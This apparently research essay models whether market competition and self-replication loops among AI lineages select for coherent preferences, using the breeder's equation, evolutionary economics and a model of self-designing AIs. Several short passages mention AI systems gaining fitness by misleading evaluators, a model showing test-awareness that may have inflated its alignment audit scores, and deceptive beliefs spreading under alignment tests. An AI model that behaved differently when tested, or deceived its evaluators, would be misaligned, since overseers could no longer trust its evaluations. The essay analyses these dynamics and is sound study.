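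The episode also shows that user reactions can be an unclear signal. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), researchers coded 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model. Other users had built their work around it, and almost any replacement would have disrupted them. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Users may also have been wrong about what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested their claims on several generations of GPT models and concluded that the change was not in empathy. And from September 2025, ChatGPT could pass sensitive conversations to a model the user hadn't chosen, so some people may have blamed or praised the wrong one.

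Coherence would probably produce an even weaker signal. Users could notice a change of tone in a single reply, but they would have to compare many conversations to discover that a model's choices do not fit one ranking.

### Alchian, Friedman and Winter on firms

Economists began a similar argument about firms in the 1950s. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian accepted that managers cannot maximize profits, because they do not know what the results of their decisions will be. He argued that economists could still predict a good deal, because the market keeps the firms that make a profit, whether through skill or luck. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows which road has them can predict where the cars will be later, although none of the drivers planned it.

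In Alchian's version, survivors need only make a profit, not the largest possible one, and do better than the competitors they actually face. If the same is true of AI, competition would remove only the models that are much less coherent than their rivals.

Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profits because firms that do not behave this way will shrink. Whether a firm makes its decisions by calculation, habit or chance, it prospers and expands if they match what a maximizer would do. Otherwise, it can survive only with outside resources. Much of the AI market has such resources, since investors and governments pay for models that have yet to make a profit.

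Sidney Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) identified a gap in Friedman's reasoning. A firm's growth makes good decisions more common only if the firm keeps making them. Suppose every firm tosses a coin each year to choose between a good plan and a bad one. The firms that choose the good plan grow, but next year they toss again. On average, half of the industry's capital will go into the good plan each year, however fast the winners grow. Selection works only if firms keep their routines for longer than the market takes to reward them. Winter and Richard Nelson later compared such routines to genes.

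A routine also has to exist before competition can favor it, and the firms that use it have to want to expand. Even then, the market tests routines only in the conditions that occur. Two firms that respond identically to normal demand may respond very differently to a crash, and competition in normal years will not favor one over the other.

The recipe is the closest thing an AI developer has to a routine, so whether Winter's condition holds depends on timing. If customers need a year to find out which models are consistent, and developers rewrite the relevant parts of their recipes every six months, the extra revenue will arrive after those parts have been replaced. A developer that permanently adopts a test for contradictory choices is a better candidate for selection than one that happens to release a coherent model.

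### When markets select accurate beliefs

Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out more exact conditions for traders in financial markets. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they asked whether traders with accurate beliefs eventually take all the wealth from those with inaccurate ones. In the simplest version, traders bet on repeated independent events and divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs. The trader with the highest value of

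log β − D(p‖b)

then ends up with nearly everything. Here β is the share of wealth that the trader saves in each round, p is the true probabilities, b is the trader's beliefs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs are exactly right.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, and Bob thinks the coin is fair. Bob's divergence is 0.020, so if both save the same share, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's grows by about 2% per round on average and doubles in about 34 rounds. The growth is very uneven, since Ann gains 20% on Bob when the coin lands heads and loses 20% when it lands tails. After four rounds, she has a 52% chance of being behind.

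Bob can win in the end if he saves more than Ann. If he saves 97% of his wealth in each round and she saves 95%, his extra saving slightly outweighs his mistake about the coin. Blume and Easley show that traders with accurate beliefs reliably win only if all traders are equally patient and the market is complete, meaning that they can trade on every possible outcome. In incomplete markets, a trader with wrong beliefs can drive out one with correct beliefs.

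Neither condition fits AI companies well. They differ in how much they reinvest in their next model, and nobody can buy insurance against every way a model might fail. A company with less coherent models could outgrow a rival by reinvesting more.

Another problem is that this market selects for accuracy, while the argument about coherent AI requires selection for coherence. Bob is perfectly coherent, since his probabilities add up and he always bets in line with them. He loses to Ann because his beliefs about the coin are false. A market that rewards accuracy can therefore eliminate coherent traders as readily as incoherent ones.

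### How much productivity growth comes from selection

Data on firms can show how strong selection has been in practice. Economists can split an industry's productivity growth much as the Price equation would. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, 2001) did this for American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987, using both multifactor productivity (output relative to all inputs) and labor productivity (output per hour worked).

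| Source of growth | Multifactor productivity | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plants improving, at their original market shares | 48% | 77% |
| Share moving to plants that were already more productive | −8% | 8% |
| Share and productivity changing together | 34% | −14% |
| New plants replacing closed ones | 26% | 29% |

The form of the Price equation used for the two AI lineages weights improvements by the new market shares, so transmission change is the sum of the first and third rows. That sum accounts for 82% of the growth in multifactor productivity and 63% of the growth in labor productivity. Shifts of market share between surviving plants, the closest match to customers moving between existing lineages, contributed very little on either measure.

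Selection was much stronger in retail. In a later study of American stores in the 1990s, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labor productivity came from new stores replacing less productive ones. But many of the new stores belonged to national chains, and when a chain opens better stores and closes worse ones, the change can be counted as selection among stores or as a firm improving itself. The same ambiguity applies when Anthropic replaces one Sonnet model with the next.

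Productive firms do not always survive, either. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied makers of simple products such as concrete and ice, for which they could measure physical output separately from price. Plants survived because they were profitable, and differences in demand affected survival more than differences in efficiency did. New plants were at least as efficient as old ones but charged lower prices, apparently because they had not yet built a customer base. If demand matters this much for such simple products, a new developer with an unusually coherent model could easily lose to a less coherent one that comes with the customer's existing software.

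## How strong selection can be with a few generations a year

Selection acts once per generation, so how much competition can raise coherence in a year depends on how many generations AI developers produce. Release histories from 2025 and 2026 show one to about six generations a year, depending on whether updates to existing models count as new generations.

### Counting generations

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, with GPT-5.1 through 5.6 and GPT-6 in between. Few of these eight steps in 15 months seem to have started from new random weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that the company released no completely new base model between February 2025 and April 2026. By that account, GPT-5 was an update of an older base, even though ChatGPT users experienced it as a different character.

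Pretraining loss offers a partial check. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and post-training does not affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The table gives some of the numbers from a Chinese report on the exchange (机器之心, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a company.

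| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 look like three generations on one base, and so do the three Claude Sonnets. But similar losses do not prove that models share a base. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score about the same, and they have different bases if The Next Web is right. He also infers from OpenAI's data that pretraining started to improve with GPT-5.3, two releases before the supposed new base. OpenAI may have continued pretraining an old model, or the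 press account may be too simple.

Google is more explicit about whether a model builds on an earlier one. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, that model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Its successor three months later was based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google releases new versions of its smaller Flash models more often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026, followed by Gemini 4 Argon in October.

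So new base models have appeared roughly once a year, and updates every two or three months. Updates should count as generations because post-training certainly has a large effect on capability and probably has a large effect on coherence. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with equally good bases still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models do overall.

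But customers cannot influence all of these generations. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August 2026, it already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of the later Fable 5.2. Customers' reactions to Fable 5.1 could have affected its successor's post-training, but they came too late to affect how Anthropic reached that loss in pretraining. Three generations a year is therefore a reasonable middle figure, though perhaps too high for selection by the market.

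### The breeder's equation per year

Breeders can also run their prediction, the selection differential times the heritability, in reverse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, dividing an observed response by the differential gives what breeders call the realized heritability. To get a yearly rate, they break the differential into parts and divide by the length of a generation:

response per year = i × r × h × σ / L

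Here i is the intensity of selection, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents' average success exceeds the average for all the competing models. The correlation between coherence and success is r, so parents chosen for their success are on average i × r standard deviations above the mean in coherence. Their successors keep a fraction h of that advantage, called the heritability. The standard deviation of coherence among the competing models is σ, and L is the length of a generation in years.

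In a hypothetical case, five developers compete, and all adopt the most successful recipe after each generation. If success follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The assumed correlation between coherence and success is 0.1, close to the product in the earlier hypothetical chain from satisfied customers to new models, and the assumed heritability is 0.3. Coherence then rises by 1.16 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.035 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.10 standard deviations a year with three generations a year.

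On the value ladders, the six models tested with and without reasoning had scores with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when reasoning was on, so selection would raise the average by slightly less than one point a year. By comparison, turning reasoning on raised the same models' average by 11 points.

Even this rate assumes that everyone copies the winner. If developers keep their own recipes and only market share changes, the standard deviation of relative fitness replaces i. That standard deviation is 0.4 in the earlier two-lineage example, where the relative fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.6, so coherence would rise by about 0.036 standard deviations a year, a third as fast.

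Copying the winner also doesn't always produce the best successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from the biologist Ronald Fisher's result that if offspring are identical to their parents, average fitness rises by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, so it can never fall. For the two lineages, the gain is 0.4² = 0.16, or 16%. The guarantee no longer holds when offspring differ a lot from their parents, as Harris expects AI models to.

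Biologists know one such exception as "survival of the flattest". A design on a high, narrow peak of fitness loses most of its offspring to the slopes, while a design on a lower, broader peak keeps them near the top. Harris gives the long-run growth rate of a population on a peak as

λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that vary, and ν is the squared ratio of the size of the mutations to the width of the peak. Take ten traits. A peak of height 2 with ν = 0.1 gives a growth rate of 0.41, while a peak of height 1.5 with ν = 0.01 gives 0.91. A recipe that once produced a brilliant model but rarely works twice could similarly lose to a duller, more reliable one.

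### Selection against drift

With only five rivals, chance alone moves average coherence considerably. The winning recipe may produce an unusually coherent or incoherent model for reasons unrelated to its success. If developers picked one of the five recipes at random, its model's coherence would typically differ from the group's average by √(1 − 1/5) = 0.89 standard deviations. Successors would inherit 0.3 of that difference, so the average would move by about 0.27 standard deviations in a random direction. This random movement, called drift, is almost eight times as large in a single generation as the change from selection.

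Selection pushes in the same direction every generation, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of generations. Random changes partly cancel out, so drift grows only with the square root of that number.

| Time | Generations | Push if r = 0.1 | Push if r = 0.5 | Typical drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 5 years | 15 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 20 years | 60 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 2.1 |

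With a correlation of 0.1, the effect of selection takes about 60 generations, or 20 years, to become as large as the effect of drift. Until then, coherence could easily fall in the market's one actual history even though selection favored it. With a correlation of 0.5, selection matches drift in two or three generations, which is less than a year. The equation breaks down by the 10.5 in the bottom row, because no score with a maximum can rise that far.

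In symbols, the push over t generations exceeds typical drift among N rivals when

t × i × r × h × σ > √t × h × σ × √(1 − 1/N)

Heritability and the spread in coherence appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

t > (1 − 1/N) / (i × r)²

More faithful inheritance would therefore make coherence change more in each generation, but the effect of selection would take just as long to distinguish from chance. That time depends on how strongly success correlates with coherence, and doubling the correlation cuts the time to a quarter.

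This result assumes that the spread in coherence stays the same. After everyone copies the winner, the developers have to change the recipe enough to become as different from each other as they were before. If they don't, selection and drift both weaken.

The comparison also assumes that passing recipes to successors adds no randomness. In the standard model from genetics, a trait is the sum of an inherited part and a non-inherited part, such as the luck of a random seed. If the inherited part makes up 30% of the variance, its standard deviation is √0.3 = 0.55, and copying a random recipe passes on all of that recipe's inherited deviation, including any part that bad luck in training had hidden. Drift is then 0.55 × 0.89 = 0.49 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.27. Heritability no longer cancels out, and the 60 generations become about 200. Even with a correlation of 0.5, selection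 needs about eight generations.

### Faster releases and more candidates

Releasing models more often speeds up selection less than proportionally, because customers have less time to judge each one. When the market's signal is weak and most of the noise averages out over time, the correlation between coherence and success grows with the square root of the time a model is on sale. If the correlation is 0.1 after four months, it is about 0.07 after two. Doubling the pace to six generations a year would then raise the yearly response from 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations, rather than to the 0.21 expected if the correlation stayed at 0.1.

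At a correlation of 0.07 and six generations a year, selection would still take 20 years, or about 120 generations, to overtake drift. Dairy breeders face a similar choice, because they can judge a bull better once his daughters have produced milk, but waiting lengthens each generation.

Slower releases would reduce the yearly response only slightly. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If every generation took six weeks longer, the yearly response would fall from 0.10 to about 0.09 standard deviations. The drop would be small because customers would have more time to compare models.

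The market may not favor the same model for a whole generation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-4 led its capability index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted slightly more than three months. A developer who spends four months copying the leader may finish after another model has taken the lead.

Adding candidates strengthens selection only slowly. The table keeps the correlation at 0.1 and the heritability at 0.3. It uses the simpler version of drift, in which heritability cancels out.

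| Candidates | Intensity | Response per generation | Generations to overtake drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.035 | 59 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.046 | 38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.075 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.116 | 7 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 10,000, a factor of 2,000, increases the response to selection by a factor of only 3.3, because very good candidates are rare and each new best is only slightly better than the previous one. The market has far fewer than 100 independent frontier recipes. A developer might compare that many small training runs, but it would have to choose between them using its own tests rather than sales.

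### How much information a choice conveys

The limit can also be measured in bits of information. When the market picks one of N recipes, its choice conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 2.3 bits for five rivals and 13.3 for 10,000 candidates. At three choices a year among five rivals, a decade of competition supplies at most 70 bits, fewer than a computer normally uses to store a nine-letter word.

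The geneticist Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) estimated that selection had added about 0.29 bits per generation in higher organisms, or roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) derived a limit for information that shows up in observable traits, which is a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism. Natural selection has produced complicated organisms at this pace because it has had hundreds of millions of generations.

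Most of the 2.3 bits would not concern coherence either. One way to measure the part that does is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of coherence among winners from the distribution among all candidates. With five rivals, this is about 0.01 bits per choice at a correlation of 0.1 and about 0.25 bits at a correlation of 0.5.

Populations that mix genes can gain information faster because they can combine good variants from many parents. David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) shows that sexual reproduction lets a species gain information at a rate that grows with the square root of its genome size. AI companies that borrow from several rivals might benefit in the same way. A company that could choose its data, graders and tests separately from five competitors would make three choices of 2.3 bits each. But customers buy whole models,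 so the company can't tell from sales which of the three made a product succeed.

Training supplies far more information than market selection does. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how developers compute the loss. They look up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, take the negative logarithm, and average such values over every token. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 20%, the word conveys log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, the same as the market's choice among five rivals. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code converts to 1.1 bits per token, so even for that model two or three tokens supply as much information as one generation of market selection, and developers pretrain on trillions of tokens.

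Post-training is less efficient, but it still provides far more information than the market does. A pass-or-fail grade on a programming task conveys at most one bit, so three graded attempts can convey as much as the market's choice. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training.

Only a little of the information in training concerns coherence, and a model does not retain all of it. The limit on selection also restricts how detailed a change can be, not how large. One bit is enough to choose between a training recipe with a strict check for contradictory choices and one without it, and that choice could change a model's coherence a great deal. A few bits a year could never specify a complicated set of values, but they could raise or lower a single quantity such as coherence if a developer had already designed the better recipe.

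### Coherence as a by-product of capability

The correlation of 0.1 in the worked case could be too low even if customers ignore consistency. When breeders select for one trait, other traits that share its causes also change, which breeders call a correlated response. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the idea in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a toy that sorts balls by size. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, so selection for smallness is also selection of green balls.

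Capability could play the same role as size. In the fitted-ranking tests by Mazeika and colleagues, coherence had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. If capability had a correlation of 0.5 with success, and coherence had no effect of its own, coherence would still have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38 with success. By the simpler calculation, the resulting selection for coherence would overtake drift in about four generations. However, the value ladders showed no such link with model size, and recent models have little room to improve on fitted rankings.

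This changes later models only if the successors of more capable models are also more coherent. They would be if capability and coherence both came from something in the training recipe, such as a good set of training tasks. But if a developer's models scored well on both because it had more computing power that year, rivals that copied its recipe might not improve on either.

Kaplan has published evidence that another trait, good behavior, may accompany capability. 机器之心 reports that automated audits of four Claude models, post-trained at the same time, gave misaligned behavior scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower is better, so the scores improved as the base models became stronger. Customers who bought the most capable of these models would also have picked the best-behaved one without trying to. However, Fable 5.2 also showed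 the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have made its behavior look better than it was. And because the four models belong to the same generation, the comparison cannot show whether the link persists in their successors.

Links between traits can also break when developers change their methods. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line to OpenAI's data in which loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Progress in capability has not sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心. If the relation between capability and pretraining loss, its most basic ingredient, can change this quickly, the relation between capability and coherence may not last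 for 60 generations, or even for four.

Selection for other traits, such as a popular tendency to agree with every user, could reduce coherence. If this tendency has a correlation of 0.3 with success and −0.4 with coherence, and is unrelated to capability, it contributes 0.3 × −0.4 = −0.12 to the correlation between coherence and success, enough to cancel a direct preference for consistency that contributes 0.1. Similarly, Harris proves that selection favors both capability and deception when misleading human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success on top of its real capability. Customers who judge consistency by impressions could likewise reward models that only seem consistent.

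Developers can also raise coherence by accident, without selection between lineages. They try to make each new model more capable, and if coherence increases with capability, it will rise in all their lineages at once through transmission change.

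## Faster loops in which models select or design their successors

Some AI systems go through rounds of selection far faster than the market does. In one experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a lineage went through 107 rounds in 75 minutes on a single graphics processor. At three generations a year, the market would take almost 36 years to go through as many. A developer could run loops like this while building a single product, so the loops might change a model's coherence before any customer sees it.

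### Selection among a model's own answers

In an experiment from July 2026, a researcher measured how a value changes when a model repeatedly trains on a selection of its own answers. They first fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, and a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on those two, and the researcher measured the value again on separate prompts. For the gambling models, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky gamble. For the insecure-code models, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure they said their coding habits were.

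The simplest prediction is that heredity is complete, so the model's next value equals the average value of the answers the judge kept. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, while predicting no change was off by 0.128.

Predicting what the judge will keep takes two more measurements. Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' value scores. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. Their product estimates the selection differential, which here is the average value of the kept answers minus the average of all six:

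selection differential ≈ spread × agreement

With a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 higher than the whole pool. The breeder's equation also includes the intensity of selection, but leaving it out hardly matters here because it is about 0.95 when a judge keeps two answers out of six. Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement matched the actual differences between the kept answers and the pool with an R² of 0.80. Part of that fit arises because the researcher calculated agreement from the same judgments that determined which answers stayed.

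In a harder test, the researcher forecast whole runs using only measurements from the first round. These forecasts missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

Most of the change came in the first few rounds. One likely reason is that the spread shrinks as the answers become more alike. If the model chooses the gamble in a share p of its answers, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when p is 50% but only 0.22 when p is 95%. In an idealized case where agreement stays at 0.5, p would rise from 50% to 75% after one round and to about 97% after two.

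This kind of selection is strong because the judge can assess the trait directly. Agreement plays the same role as the correlation between coherence and success in the market, which was set at 0.1 in the worked case. With an agreement of 0.5 and complete heredity, the trait's average moves by about half a standard deviation per round, roughly 14 times as much as in the market case.

Two interventions worked as the formula predicts, although the researcher tried each only once. Adding the base model's answers to a pool that had become too uniform restored the spread, and a value that had been stuck began to move. Switching to a judge that always preferred the least risky answer, which makes the agreement −1, reversed a run that had climbed to near the top of the scale.

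Chance still affected the results. The researcher simulated the loop with random noise in the measurements, the judge's choices and the training, and the simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 and 1.20 times per run). Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement, because a judge's preferences depend on the answers it chooses from, which training keeps changing. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this raised some values and lowered others. In Eicher's (2026) simulation of selection by alignment tests, the deceptive beliefs that took over also varied unpredictably, even when test accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with a model's true value.

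The experiment used small models, short loops and a simple training method, so the formula may not work as well for a frontier model. The experiment also tracked which values the models held rather than how coherent those values were.

### What a judge would need to see

A judge can recognize a preference for gambling in a single answer, but coherence is a property of a set of choices, so a judge that grades answers one at a time cannot select for it directly. The judge would have to compare whole sets of choices. For example, a model could choose between every pair of seven options, 21 pairs in all, six times over, and the judge could keep the two sets of choices with the fewest cycles. The researcher would then need to test the model on new options to find out whether it had learned to be consistent or had only memorized two good sets of answers.

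Coherence could still rise as a by-product. When a gambling model goes from choosing the gamble 50% of the time to 97%, the chance that two of its answers to the same question differ falls from 50% to about 6%. Whether the model's choices also come to fit a single ranking depends on whether the judge's preferences fit one, as with any grader in post-training. Traits that the judge ignores may also persist, because the model trains on its own outputs, as in the owl experiments.

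A model may also become less random just from training on its own answers. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) measures this by the share of a model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, that remains after each round. A model that kept 90% per round would have about 66% left after four rounds. A less random model would contradict itself less often on many coherence tests, even if nothing had selected for consistency. Researchers studying coherence in such a loop would need to measure entropy as well, to distinguish the effect of reduced randomness from that of selection.

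### How faithfully self-replicating models copy themselves

A model can also shape its successor by writing the program that builds it, as in the toy experiment where every child inherited a harmless typo. Other experiments in the same study, *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tracked inheritance over many generations.

Copying became more accurate under selection. In one population, the first program made exact copies about 5.5% of the time. Every program had the same computing budget, and those that produced fewer broken offspring left more descendants. After 16 generations, the survivors made exact copies 92% of the time.

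Material deteriorated when it made no difference to survival. One lineage carried 100 lines of factual questions and answers, and its model could answer all the questions at the start. After 300 steps, 26 lines had changed and the model answered 84 questions correctly. Coherence might erode in the same way if nothing selected for it, even in a lineage that copied itself well.

Heredity can also be strong for one part of a model and weak for another. The study trained a new model on about two billion tokens of text and probabilities from the language model Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The new model copied the short replication program almost perfectly, but on benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing.

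### Harris's tree of designs

More capable systems could change their design instead of copying it. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) calls this recursive self-design. An AI system proposes changes to an agent, its tools or its instructions. Tests influence which changed versions survive, and the survivors can start the next round. The AI does not have to rewrite its weights.

Harris models mathematically where such a process leads in the long run. Each program proposes possible successors, with a probability for each. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors. People thus control reproduction but not design, which makes this a breeder scenario in the dispute over evolvable AI.

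Harris represents the possible AI designs as a tree that only branches forward. DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a biological population can settle into a stable mix of types. An AI system, by contrast, might design a successor that has little in common with it. The number of different programs that can fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage will practically never return to an old design.

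A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent. Start with one unit of the program and let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants s generations later. The lineage exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Each generation multiplies Z by the average fitness within the lineage, so g is the geometric mean of those averages over time. Suppose lineage A's average fitness alternates between 3 and 1, while lineage B's is always 1.8. A has the higher ordinary average, 2, but its g is √3, or about 1.73. After 20 generations, A has grown by a factor of about 59,000 and B by about 127,000.

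A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it does at first.

Some practical evidence suggests that a program's own performance poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own code while the language model inside them stays the same. Two earlier methods, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, use agents' test scores to choose which ones to build on. The correlation between these scores and the best result among an agent's descendants was only about 0.27 to 0.44. When Wang and colleagues instead pooled the test results of an agent's known descendants,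 the correlation rose to 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on another.

Their agents improved from 40% to 56.7% on a set of 60 programming tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%. The difference is only two tasks, so the correlations are more informative, although each comes from a different search. If the same is true of commercial models, customers who choose the best current model may be choosing a lineage with poor prospects.

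### Why fitness need not rise, and how locked copies change that

Fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, and every successor could be half as fit as its parent. People can withhold computing power from a bad design, but they cannot give it to a better one that no program has proposed. A temporary fall in fitness may also be a necessary step toward a much better design. According to the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), actual self-improving agents usually improve for a while and then level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well the loop measures improvement.

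Harris shows that a population's average fitness converges to f*, the highest fitness that any reachable program attains or approaches, if fitness has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition called η-locking. This condition requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies.

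For example, suppose f* is 2 and η is 10%. Eventually a program with a fitness of, say, 1.95 appears, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation. The group of locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 grows faster than the rest of the population. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Fitter programs that are not locked lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so outside that group they multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over. If it starts as one program in a thousand, it becomes half of the population within about 266 generations.

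Under a weaker condition, where every program has a 10% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the guaranteed long-run geometric mean of fitness is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This is because the lineage has to take that 10% chance in every generation, rather than just once as a locked copy does. If fitness has no upper limit, poor designs can repeatedly make up a large part of the population even with locking.

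Saved model weights resemble a locked copy because a computer can reproduce them exactly, but they have no descendants unless someone keeps giving them computing power. *Hyperagents* (2026) compares two arrangements close to Harris's examples. In one, the system keeps an archive of earlier agents that can become parents again. In the other, each new agent replaces its predecessor, as in the line of single successors.

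Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behavior, merging and the reuse of parts from older systems, all of which could matter for real AI. The model also tracks population shares as if the population were infinite, so a good design never disappears through bad luck, as it easily could with only five rivals.

### If coherence raises fitness

Harris's proof that selection can favor both capability and deception doesn't depend on what the second trait is, so it also works for coherence. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of a part from capability and a part from coherence, and programs pass on the two traits independently. The maximum fitness is then the sum of the two parts' maximums. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, average fitness converges to this maximum, which can happen only if the average of each part converges to its own maximum.

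Coherence may make its maximum contribution to fitness before it is perfect. If the people or tests that allocate computing power cannot detect contradictions that occur in fewer than one choice in a thousand, selection does not favor models that contradict themselves less often than that.

In this model, a type with even a tiny advantage eventually takes over, but it may take a long time. If coherence raises fitness by 1%, a coherent type that starts as one program in a thousand needs about 694 generations to reach half of the population. That would take 231 years at three generations a year, but only about eight hours at the pace of the fastest self-replicating lineage.

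The result also changes if greater coherence reduces capability. Suppose one design gets 1.8 units of fitness from capability and 0.2 from coherence, while another gets 2.0 and 0.05. The second has the higher total, 2.05 to 2.0, so selection favors the less coherent design. In a loop that rewrites coding agents, selection would probably favor coherence only where inconsistency makes the agent fail tests, for example when it undoes its own earlier work.

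### If coherence only helps a lineage preserve its design

Coherence might also spread without making any program more successful. A system with stable preferences might design successors that share them, while one without might design something different each time. This is an inference from Harris's framework, not one of its results.

Suppose coherent and incoherent programs are equally fit. Coherent programs produce coherent successors 99% of the time, and incoherent programs do so 5% of the time. The coherent share, c, stops changing when losses equal gains:

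0.01 × c = 0.05 × (1 − c)

This gives c = 83%. Coherence becomes common because it lasts. The selection term in the Price equation is zero, so transmission accounts for the whole change. The result also depends on the 5% rate at which incoherent programs produce coherent ones. Without it, the coherent share would shrink by 1% every generation toward zero.

Preserving a design can also make a lineage grow faster. Suppose two programs have the same fitness of 2, and any successor with an altered design fails. If one program preserves its design in 95% of its successors and the other in 60%, their lineages multiply by 1.9 and 1.2 per generation, so selection favors the program that copies itself more faithfully. Much the same process raised exact copying from 5.5% to 92% in the self-replicating models.

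But a lineage that preserves its design too well can stop improving. A program with a fitness of 1.5 that preserves its design 99% of the time grows by a factor of 1.485 per generation. A less faithful lineage that finds a design with a fitness of 2 and preserves it 80% of the time grows by a factor of 1.6. To keep up with its competitors, a coherent system would have to preserve its preferences while improving its abilities.

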